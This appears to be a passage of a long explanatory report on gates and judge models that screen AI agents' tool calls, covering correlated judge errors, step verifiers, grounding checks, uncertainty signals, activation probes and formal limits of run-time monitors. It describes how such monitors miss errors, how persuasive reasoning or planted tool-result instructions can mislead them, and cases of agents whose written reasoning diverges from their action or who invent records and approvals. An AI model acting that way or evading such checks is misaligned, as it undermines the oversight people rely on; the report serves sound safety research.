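A judge helps only when it is right about something the agent got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem as a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

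p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, so the second model would miss about four times as many of the first one's errors as it would if the errors were independent.

People often recommend choosing a judge from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using small classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why lowering the correlation helps so little. In the example above, cutting it to 0.26 lowers the shared errors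 from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving the judge's own error rate lowers them to 2.9%. A more accurate judge therefore helps more than one from a different family, at least at error rates like these. The models in that study judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's output.

Other studies also find that models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was greatest among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of how well models in a team read one another's intentions, found that mixing models removes errors specific to one model but not those that arise because the case is hard. Using a model with a different design doesn't solve the problem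 either. When Jev, the decision model on which Kev is patterned, made its most confident errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap may have arisen because human graders followed conventions that the models hadn't been told about.

JevAct tested several judges in the same gate, which allows a small direct comparison. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 67.3% of airline runs when it judged its own proposals and 72.0% when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them. Haiku succeeded on 65.3% as its own judge and 66.0% with GPT-4.1 as judge. Both did slightly better when the other model judged, but the differences are small and the code checks were running in every case.

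A fixed judge can also become less reliable when the agent is upgraded. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that fixed judges wrongly accepted more failed coding patches as the agents that wrote them became more capable, perhaps because a strong agent's mistakes look more like good work. The judges in that study reviewed finished patches, but a gate that reviews plans faces the same risk. After every upgrade, its operator would have to measure again how often the judge accepts bad plans.

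Giving a judge different evidence can help where changing the model can't. In the retail test where the lookup hid a second customer with the same name, any judge would have read the same misleading result as the agent, but asking for the street distinguished the two customers. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic also strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though new rules about handling data also contributed.

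### Is a fallible judge worth having?

The main argument for judges is that nobody can write a rule for every case. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Few companies would have a rule against deleting the closest match, but a judge can detect that the user never chose that job.

Critics object that this only uses one unreliable model to check another. Defenders can reply that the judge has an easier task, because it only has to determine whether the customer asked for one particular thing, while the agent has to work out what to do over a long conversation. JevAct's precision gives this reply some support, since 32 of the judge's 34 objections to the labelled calls were right. Objections from such a judge deserve attention, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a call is safe.

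A miss leaves the user no worse off than having no gate, but only if the gate doesn't make people less careful. Auto mode replaces requests for approval, so a user who used to read each one carefully may lose protection. Anthropic concedes this and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Unpredictable verdicts are a stronger objection to using a judge when code could settle the question. Google Cloud suggests giving the judge a rule that refunds must not exceed $80. Code would apply that limit the same way every time, whereas a model might occasionally get it wrong and costs more to run. A judge makes more sense for questions like whether the customer wanted a refund.

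A judge may still miss the cases no rule anticipates, which are the reason for using one. JevAct's judge answers a fixed list of questions, so it missed wrong calls that no question covered, much as a written rule would. Google's check on the user's intent is open-ended and might catch more of them, but no published rates show whether it does. Anthropic's 52 real cases come closest to measuring this. In those cases, the judge's usual mistake was to conclude that the user had given permission when they had not.

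## Can a gate check the reasoning itself?

A gate can test an agent's written reasoning, but each available test measures something narrower than whether the reasoning is sound. Checking only the action doesn't show this either, because a model can choose the right action for a bad reason or the wrong action for a good one.

The broken kettle can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose the shop refunds goods damaged in delivery once they have come back.

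| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The courier broke the kettle, it is back, and the model applies the clause on delivery damage | The model applies the clause correctly, but the returns record is wrong and the kettle is still in the courier's van |
| Unsound reasoning | The model thinks the clause covers any broken kettle, and the courier happened to break this one | The model thinks the clause covers any broken kettle, and the customer dropped this one |

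The model proposes the same call each time: initiate_refund(7315, $40). A gate with reliable records of who broke the kettle and where the kettle is could distinguish right actions from wrong ones, but not sound reasoning from unsound, because that difference lies in how the model read the clause. The shop loses nothing if the model misreads the clause when the courier did break the kettle, but the same misreading could lead the model to refund the next customer who drops one.

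*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often the quality of a step doesn't match the outcome of the run. Experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were wrong, depending on the type of task. In failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% were helpful. The wrong steps include bad tool calls as well as bad reasoning, so these figures do not isolate unsound reasoning.

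### Marking each step

A step verifier is a model that reads a piece of reasoning and marks each step as right or wrong. Most tests of step verifiers use mathematics. *ProcessBench*, from 2024, gives the verifier a worked solution and asks it to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score combines two rates:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

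Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error, and b is the share of flawless solutions it accepts. A verifier that approves everything has a = 0 and scores zero.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from recent mathematics olympiads. Experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A specialised verifier that had scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* scored 37.3 on the new test, while GPT-5 scored highest at 69.7. Weak verifiers approved nearly every step. The scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do much better at mathematics.

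Pandit and colleagues also point out that process reward models, a common type of step verifier, measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. If the courier broke the kettle, such a verifier might approve the step that misreads the clause, because the refund is still correct.

Agents make mistakes that have no close equivalent in mathematics. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, an agent accepts a user's claim without looking it up. The best of the 20 models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of runs. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity, since two experts working separately agreed on only 89.1% of steps. But the models read the whole run, including what happened after each step, which a gate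 could not see.

### Translating the reasoning into logic

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic solver for part of the verification. A language model translates each reasoning step into a formula, and the solver compares it with the facts established so far.

1. If the formula contradicts those facts, the step fails.
2. If it follows from them, the step passes and joins them.
3. If neither holds, the model looks for a premise, in the source text or in common sense, that would make the step follow. If it cannot find one, the step fails as "ungrounded".

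A judge model can then check whether the source supports each premise, or whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.

Suppose the refund agent reasons: "The customer dropped the kettle. The shop refunds goods damaged in delivery. So the shop owes a refund." The conclusion requires that the damage happened in delivery, and nothing in the conversation establishes that. The step should fail, and a gate that checks only the call would miss the error. But if the translating model repeats the agent's mistake by writing both "dropped" and "damaged in delivery" as damaged(kettle), the conclusion follows and the solver approves it.

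Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Its answers were right 76% to 81% of the time overall, and 84% to 94% of the time when the reasoning passed, so a pass is informative. Few pieces of reasoning passed, however. The published rates imply the following results for a gate that blocked every answer whose reasoning failed:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Right answers blocked | Wrong answers let through |
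|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Biomedical | 25% | 74% | 21% |
| Tax law | 15% | 83% | 10% |

Some of the correct answers that were blocked may have rested on unsound reasoning, in which case the check worked as intended. But a gate would still have stopped a correct answer, which few businesses would accept in most cases. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises. It cannot guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation is accurate.

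### Checking claims against a source

A simpler test is whether the agent's sources support what it writes. A December 2025 post by vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes HaluGate, a system that checks this. In the post's example, a tool returns 1887–1889 as the Eiffel Tower's construction dates and 330 metres as its height, but the model's answer gives 1950 and 500 metres.

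HaluGate first checks whether the user's question is factual. A small detector then marks the words in the reply that the tool results don't support. Another model labels each marked passage as contradicted or unverifiable, or as supported if the detector was wrong. The full check adds 76 to 162 milliseconds.

On its own, the detector misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are false. The labelling model can remove false flags, but it reads only the flagged passages, so it cannot recover hallucinations the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole system.

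HaluGate checks the reply to the user, which comes after the agent has made its tool calls. A developer could apply the same check to the text of a proposed email. The check might catch "Your refund of $400 has gone through" when the payment tool had returned $40. It could not verify a claim that no source addresses, and it would treat a false record as true.

### The evidence-quoting rule

The Instruction Completion Protocol checks for support before the agent acts. The checking model must copy its evidence from the source before it marks an item as known. If a customer wants a refund paid into a bank account but never gives the number, the checker has nothing to copy, so the rule stops an invented number, however plausible. Software should also confirm that the copied words appear in the source, because a model can invent quotations too.

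A genuine quotation can still support the wrong value. Suppose the agent proposes account 4417. The customer may have written, "Please don't pay into 4417," which the checker misreads as an instruction to use it. A message from March may give 4417 as the account, but the customer has changed banks since. Or 4417 may be a parcel number. The digits appear in the source each time, so an exact text match would succeed. Requiring the whole sentence to be quoted would make these errors easier for a person or a judge model to notice, but code would still confirm only that the words exist.

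Quoting also leaves unchecked whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The model can copy the clause on delivery damage word for word and still apply it to a kettle that the customer dropped.

### Holding an edit until the agent has looked

The protocol includes no trials of the quoting rule, but a related idea has worked well in programming. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, which holds back a coding agent's changes until the agent has examined the relevant code.

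Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the program. It lists what the agent should inspect before each kind of change, such as every function that calls the one it wants to edit. Ordinary software then links each requirement to pieces of code and drops any it cannot link. As the agent works, this software marks requirements as met based on what the agent has opened, searched or run, not on what it claims to have inspected.

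When the agent proposes an edit a, ECLoop works out which requirements are still missing:

U(a) = { c ∈ C : c applies to a, and c is not yet met }

Here C is the set of requirements. If U(a) is empty, the edit goes ahead. Otherwise ECLoop holds it and shows the agent what is missing. After three holds on the same target, it lets the edit through and records the gap, so ECLoop is not a strict brake.

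Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. With ECLoop, GPT-5-mini fixed 68.0% of the bugs, up from 56.2%, and MiniMax-M2.5 fixed 80.6%, up from 75.8%. Gains were similar when the models ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool, and token use fell slightly in every case. When the models instead reviewed and revised their own finished patches, their scores fell by 1.4 and 1.8 points.

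The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, on a sample of 100 bugs. The full system fixed 68. It fixed 58 when it gave advice about missing evidence but didn't hold the edit, and 63 when it held the edit without giving advice. The sample is small, but the result suggests that holding the edit helps more than advice alone.

In the airline jobs, a gate that required the agent to read a record before changing it showed no sign of helping. ECLoop's requirements are specific to each bug, which may explain the difference, although the tasks also differ greatly. The ECLoop results count how many bugs were fixed, not how many hallucinations were stopped. Like the airline gate, ECLoop can confirm only that the agent looked at the evidence, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still misinterpret it.

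### Signs that the model is unsure

Another group of methods ignores the content of the reasoning and estimates how uncertain the model is. Semantic entropy does this by asking the same question several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and measuring how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.922 bits. The probabilities of the model's individual words had indicated complete certainty in D, which was wrong. The entropy was above a threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

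*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested such signals on tool calls by eight small open models. Each signal's score is roughly the chance that it rates a wrong call as more uncertain than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.72 across all the answerable tasks. A simpler signal, based on the probability the model assigned to its original call, scored 0.76 without any extra samples. At 0.76, the right call is still rated as more uncertain in about a quarter of such pairs.

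These signals also fail when a model is consistently wrong. In the test where a search hid a customer's second reservation, the newest agents almost always cancelled the one they could see. Repeating the question would have produced near-perfect agreement on an action they should have checked with the user.

Even accurate confidence at each step doesn't show how reliable a long plan is, because that also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of error at each of ten steps and estimates that chance correctly. Its chance of completing a run without error is about 60% if the errors are independent, 95% if they all occur in the same runs, and 50% if no two ever occur in the same run.

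Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point formally and show that errors at different steps were linked in real runs. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. Agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict reliability better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence in later steps.

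### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three open models to detect hallucinated tool calls. They labelled a call as hallucinated if its tool or arguments differed from a reference answer, so the label also covers ordinary mistakes.

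The best probe, for gpt-oss-20b, was right 86% of the time. Never raising an alarm would have been right about 76% of the time, because that share of the model's calls were correct. The probe caught 53% of the wrong calls, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Asking the model three times and looking for disagreement caught 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms, but it takes more computing time. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right 74% of the time, while never raising an alarm would have been right 83% of the time.

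A probe's advantage over methods that read text is that it does not rely on the model's own account of its reasons. But it gives a score without identifying the faulty premise, and a company that uses a closed model through an online service usually cannot access the activations.

### Written reasoning and the action can come apart

Methods that check written reasoning rely on a connection between the reasoning and the action. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. A model writes its reasoning and then its tool call, but the call doesn't have to follow from the reasoning. For example, an angry customer might sway a model towards a refund, and the model might then justify it with a plausible argument from the shop's policy.

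*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a visible mismatch between written reasoning and the final decision. The test cases were appeals by patients whose health insurer had refused to approve a treatment. In one, the patient had not completed the required drug treatment, so the refusal should have stood. Two comparison systems, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly wrote that the patient did not meet the criteria but overturned the refusal anyway. One of them had first written a long plan with a decision tree, which it did not follow.

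A gate could catch this kind of mismatch by comparing the stated conclusion with the proposed action. It could not catch the refund to the angry customer that way, because the argument and the action match in that case.

Feng and colleagues found that a model can also improve its written reasoning without improving its decisions. When their model failed the logic check, they gave it the errors and asked it to revise its reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. This is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, since neither study examined what happened inside the model, but it is a reason to be cautious about any gate that lets an agent rewrite its reasoning until it passes.

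Reasoning that passes a check is therefore not enough to approve an action, and it is a poor reason to relax the rules on the action itself. Flawed reasoning is not enough to block an action either, since Fan and colleagues' successful runs included wrong steps, but a failed check is a good reason to look again or ask the user.

Reading the reasoning also exposes a gate to persuasive explanations, which is why Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its Claude Code judge.

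### Two prototypes with strong claims

*Box Maze* (Zou, 2025) proposes software that would control a model's reasoning through a timestamped memory, a consistency check and a set of fixed limits. It reports that failures fell from about 40% to below 1%. However, the paper states that its experiments only prompted DeepSeek-V3, Doubao and Qwen to role-play the software's rules, and Zou did not build the software itself. The test scenarios put emotional pressure on the models, for example by claiming that a user's survival depended on the model admitting to a conversation that never took place.

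The main comparison used 20 of the roughly 50 scenarios. A single failure would be 5%, so "below 1%" must mean there were none, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. Another test removed one component at a time and gives failure rates of 45%, 28% and 35% from ten scenarios each, which is impossible if each scenario counts as one pass or failure. The reported scenarios tested conversation rather than tool calls, and no separate program could stop the model, so the experiments tested a set of instructions, not a gate.

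Seck's system, Cognitive Core, is a working program that splits a decision into separate operations, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and arguing against the draft decision, and records the output of each. A final operation decides whether the result can take effect or must wait for a person.

Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 insurance appeals and reports 10 correct decisions, compared with 6 and 5 for the comparison systems. But the case-by-case results list two of Cognitive Core's decisions as wrong, so its score should be 9. By the same count, the other systems scored 5 and 4. Seck describes one of Cognitive Core's errors as a hard case that all three systems got wrong, and the other as unique to Cognitive Core, which sent an appeal back to the insurer over a procedural fault when it should have let the refusal stand.

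Cognitive Core held both of its wrong decisions for review, and Seck concludes that it made no "silent errors", but it also held five of its nine correct decisions. Picking seven of the 11 cases at random would catch both errors 38% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the system can detect its own bad reasoning. The comparison with the other systems is also uneven, because the prompts Seck describes gave them four possible outcomes and no option to refer a case to a person. Seck chose the cases to expose the failures that Cognitive Core was designed to address. Seck also describes what a reviewer would probably notice in the two held errors, but did not test whether a reviewer would correct them.

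## What limits hold for every gate, however well built?

A gate must rule on an action before the rest of the run happens, using only the information it receives. Better rules and stronger judge models help within those limits but cannot remove them. Computer scientists worked out the timing limit for ordinary programs long before language model agents existed.

### Violations that show at a definite point

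Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows at some finite point and cannot be repaired afterward. "Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property because once the forbidden message is sent, no later step can undo the violation.

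In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable runs and σ[..i] the first i steps of a run σ. P is a safety property if, for every unacceptable run σ, there is some i such that

σ[..i] τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

The shop's $200 refund limit meets this condition, but the rule "every payment must eventually be confirmed" does not. An agent that has to confirm each refund by email could always send the email later, just as an agent under Agent-C's After rule could always close its file later. Computer scientists use the term "liveness property" for a rule that any unfinished run could still satisfy.

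Schneider gives a similar example, in which a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the service is delivered, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

A deadline is of limited help. "Confirm within ten steps" and "Confirm within ten minutes" are both safety properties. A monitor can enforce the first by halting the agent before the eleventh step, which keeps the agent from breaking the rule but leaves the customer without an email. No monitor can enforce the second this way, because the clock keeps running after the agent stops.

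A hallucinated result can lead an agent to omit an action. If the agent wrongly treats an email as already sent, it makes no call, and a gate has nothing to block. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that models used to monitor agents, and the benchmarks for those models, mostly check whether the agent is doing something forbidden.

### Holding an action back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, asked what a monitor gains if it can do more than halt a program. They studied edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it again later. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves any run that already obeys the rule. Only the combination is interesting, because a monitor can be transparent by allowing everything and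 can usually be sound by blocking everything.

Edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties, including the rule that no payment may go unconfirmed. The monitor holds each payment until its confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never goes out.

For an agent, this works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having happened. A manager can approve a refund while it waits, but the agent should email the customer only after the payment system reports success. If the gate holds the refund, that report never comes, and the agent either waits forever or announces a refund that hasn't happened.

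Most gates must allow or block each call immediately. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no such gate can exactly enforce the payment rule if payments are irreversible. The gate must allow the payment to leave the honest run "pay, confirm" unchanged, but it cannot take the money back if the confirmation never comes.

### Exact enforcement when the facts are right

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access. Code can check the limit and the revocation, but checking whether an email contains personal data requires a judge model, which may get it wrong.

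Ray's first theorem assumes that the gate always answers such questions correctly. Under that assumption, a gate can exactly enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise whether a run is still acceptable. For the transfer limit, the gate needs to keep a running total for each recipient and day, and for the revocation it needs to remember one fact.

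If the policy is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by keeping its record up to date and blocking any action that would make the run unacceptable. If the policy is not a safety property, some forbidden run could still become acceptable after every step. Blocking any action in that run would also block an acceptable run that starts the same way, so the gate must allow each action and therefore the whole forbidden run.

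Even with correct facts, a gate cannot predict every violation. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that an exact monitor exists only if an algorithm can always decide whether the run so far is forbidden. This is easy when the forbidden thing is a named action, such as deleting a database, and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. But no algorithm can examine any given program before it runs and always determine whether that program will delete the database, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

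This is a good reason to put a coding agent's gate between the program and the database instead of relying on a check of the program's text. It isn't evidence that gates that read code often fail, because the theorem sets no minimum on the average error. The theorem also doesn't cover programs guaranteed to finish within a number of steps that can be calculated beforehand, since one can run those in a sandbox and see what they do.

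*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) estimates that rules in code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks. The share of hallucinated plans that such rules could stop may be much lower, because many of those plans break no written requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates run-time monitors as the most practical form of protection but says their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon.

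Exact rules can contain mistakes that software cannot always find. For example, a developer might want to know whether a rule could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up. A program can answer it if counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. This simpler language can express spending limits and quotas, so anyone who has a model compile a policy into rules would do well to use it.

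### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

When code can't settle the question, the gate has to work from an estimate. Suppose a judge rates every proposed action as low, medium or high risk, and a test gives these results:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Bad actions | 2% | 8% | 90% |

A gate that blocks only actions rated high misses 10% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones. If it also blocks every action rated medium, it misses 2% of bad actions and blocks 20% of good ones. If it instead blocks a random half of the actions rated medium, it misses 6% of bad actions and blocks 12.5% of good ones.

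No other rule based on these ratings does better. The share of bad actions that get a rating, divided by the share of good actions that get it, is 18 for high, about 0.5 for medium and 0.025 for low. The higher this ratio, the more bad actions a gate catches for the same rate of false blocks, so it should block high ratings first, then medium, then low. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates. The best available pairs of error rates form a curve, and no rule that uses the same information can get below it.

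The curve for a judge's ratings limits only gates that rely on those ratings. A stronger judge may produce more useful ratings from the same conversation. But the conversation also has a curve, and no judge that reads only the conversation can beat it.

More information can lower the curve if the judge can use it. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with identical actions and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from an untrusted tool result in the other. No judge could distinguish the versions better than chance using the call alone. When a 7-billion-parameter model also received the source of the instruction, it rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and rated the two versions equally in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter model rated them equally in every pair.

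### When a false record looks like a true one

For a gate that reads only what the agent read, the trade-off can become as bad as it could possibly be. Take the returns record that shows a kettle as back whether it is in the warehouse or still in the courier's van. If the conversation looks the same in both cases too, the gate must treat both the same way. Whatever share of the bad refunds it blocks, it blocks the same share of the good ones:

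false-block rate = 1 − miss rate

Without a record of which returned kettles have reached the warehouse, a gate that stops 90% of the refunds for kettles still in the van would also stop 90% of the refunds for kettles that have arrived. A better prompt or a larger judge model wouldn't change this, but a scan at the warehouse shelf would.

Asking a model several times doesn't help either, because every sample draws on the same false record. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, lists this kind of false agreement among the weaknesses of consistency checks.

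An agent that relies on a false record isn't hallucinating, because it has grounds for its action, but an earlier hallucination may have created the record. Suppose the agent invents a manager's approval for a refund on Monday and saves it in the customer's notes. On Tuesday it reads the notes and proposes the refund. A gate that looked for the approval on Monday could have caught the invention, but a gate that checks the notes on Tuesday finds an approval there. The silent wrong states that Reddy and colleagues studied cause the same difficulty, because a wrongly cancelled booking looks like any other cancelled booking.

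### Setting a threshold from examples

A company that uses a judge will usually want a limit on misses. One way to get it is to calibrate the threshold on known bad actions. The operator collects n of them, has the judge score each for risk, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down

The gate then blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold. With 39 bad examples and a 10% target, k is 4, so at most three of the 39 fall below the threshold. If future bad actions resemble the examples, the expected miss rate is at most 10%. If k is 0, there are too few examples to justify any threshold, so the gate blocks everything.

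Ray tried this with 23 judge models on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the attack benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were harmful goals that an attacker might hide in a tool result. With a 5% target, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything.

A perfect judge would have had the same result, so it can't be used to evaluate the judges. A 5% target needs at least 19 bad examples, because 5% of the number of bad examples plus one must be at least 1. Each calibration used half of the examples, which included only 17 or 18 bad ones.

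With a 10% target, k was 1, so the threshold fell to the lowest score of any bad example. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, then missed about 1% of the bad instructions but falsely blocked 78% of the good ones (95% interval 66% to 90%). A few bad examples with low scores are enough to cause this. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the same target with only 3% false blocks, so the 78% is a poor guide to how often judges block good actions in general. Both test sets are small, and the AgentDojo items were instructions without the conversation that a real gate could read.

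Long runs need far more calibration examples. To keep the chance of any miss in a 50-step run below 10%, the simplest method divides that target by 50, leaving 0.2% per step, which requires at least 499 bad examples. Calibrating on complete runs avoids the division, but those runs have to resemble the agent's runs in actual use. An attacker who manipulates what a judge reads can also raise its miss rate well above the calibrated level.

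Good examples are much easier to collect than bad ones, but they can't replace them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study an idealised detector that receives an endless stream of true statements and must eventually work out whether a language model produces any false ones. They prove that this is impossible in most cases, because a statement missing from the stream may be false or may not have come up yet. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed in every case their framework covers. The proof doesn't establish how many labelled examples the detector needs, and it concerns a model's whole output rather than single actions. Still, it suggests that a company should keep and label its agents' mistakes, because a log of successful runs won't be enough.

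### Blocking changes what comes next

The trade-off curve assumes that the agent would propose the same actions with or without the gate. An agent running in a loop usually won't, because the model reads each rejection before it proposes another action.

Ray proves that this can make tests without the gate useless for predicting how the gate will perform. For example, two refund agents might behave identically when nothing blocks them. Each agent's first action is bad 20% of the time, and its second is always good. After a block, agent A hands the customer to a person, which is always fine. Agent B tries another order number, which is wrong half the time.

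Suppose the judge gives every action the same score and the shop tolerates no misses. The gate must then block each agent's first action, which stops an average of 0.8 good actions per run. It can allow agent A's second action but must block agent B's, which stops another 0.5. The total is 0.8 for agent A and 1.3 for agent B, although their scores and their logs without a gate are identical, so the shop could not have determined from those logs which agent it had.

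The same dependence can make it useful for a gate to remember what it has blocked. Ray describes a two-step model in which a second proposal is much more likely to be bad if the blocked first one had a high risk score. The gate must not let a bad action through in more than 5% of runs. The best gate with full memory blocks 0.55 good actions per run, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold. This is a toy model, but many real gates use a fixed threshold, including JevAct with its 5% cut-off.

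Ray also ran a small agent through AgentDojo with and without gates. These tests measure whether the agent carried out instructions that an attacker planted in tool results, not whether it hallucinated.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Light gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In one group of 560 runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across the whole test, the light gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

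Ray then repeated 389 of the cases and compared the outcomes one by one. With the strict gate, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but 5 succeeded that had failed without it. For the light gate the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the new successes to blocked agents taking a different route, where they may run into a different attack.

That is plausible, but some of these reversals may be noise. Without any gate, the same three groups of tasks produced 45 successful attacks in the main test and 38 in the repeat, so results vary from run to run. The 5 and the 22 are therefore better read as upper estimates of the harm the gates caused. The attack rates don't carry over to hallucination, but the mechanism should, since an agent whose made-up order number is blocked can invent another. Blocks can also keep an agent from finishing useful work when there is no attacker. In a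 test of guardrails for coding agents, *AgentGuard* (2026) counted 55 of 300 runs in which the agent left harmless work unfinished after an intervention.

### Errors over fifty steps

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, 2% of its proposed actions are bad, and the gate blocks only the high ratings from the earlier example. It therefore misses 10% of bad actions and falsely blocks 5% of good ones. The chance that a given step is bad and gets through is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one bad action passes is

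1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 ≈ 9.5%

The same calculation for other settings gives:

| The gate blocks | Chance that a bad action passes | Expected false blocks | Expected true blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| High ratings | 9.5% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Medium and high ratings | 2.0% | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| Everything | 0% | 49 | 1 |

Blocking high ratings is much better than having no gate, but nearly three-quarters of the blocks stop a good action, and about 92% of runs contain at least one false block. Although the judge in this example is fairly accurate, false blocks outnumber true ones because the agent proposes 49 good actions for every bad one. Blocking medium ratings as well reduces the remaining risk by about four-fifths, but it also stops about ten good actions per run, which few users would tolerate.

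The result doesn't depend much on the misses being independent. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed 50 × 0.002, or 10%, however the misses are distributed, and it is lower if they cluster in a few bad runs. The more doubtful assumption is that the agent keeps proposing bad actions at the same 2% rate after the gate starts blocking them.

### Perfect scores on small tests

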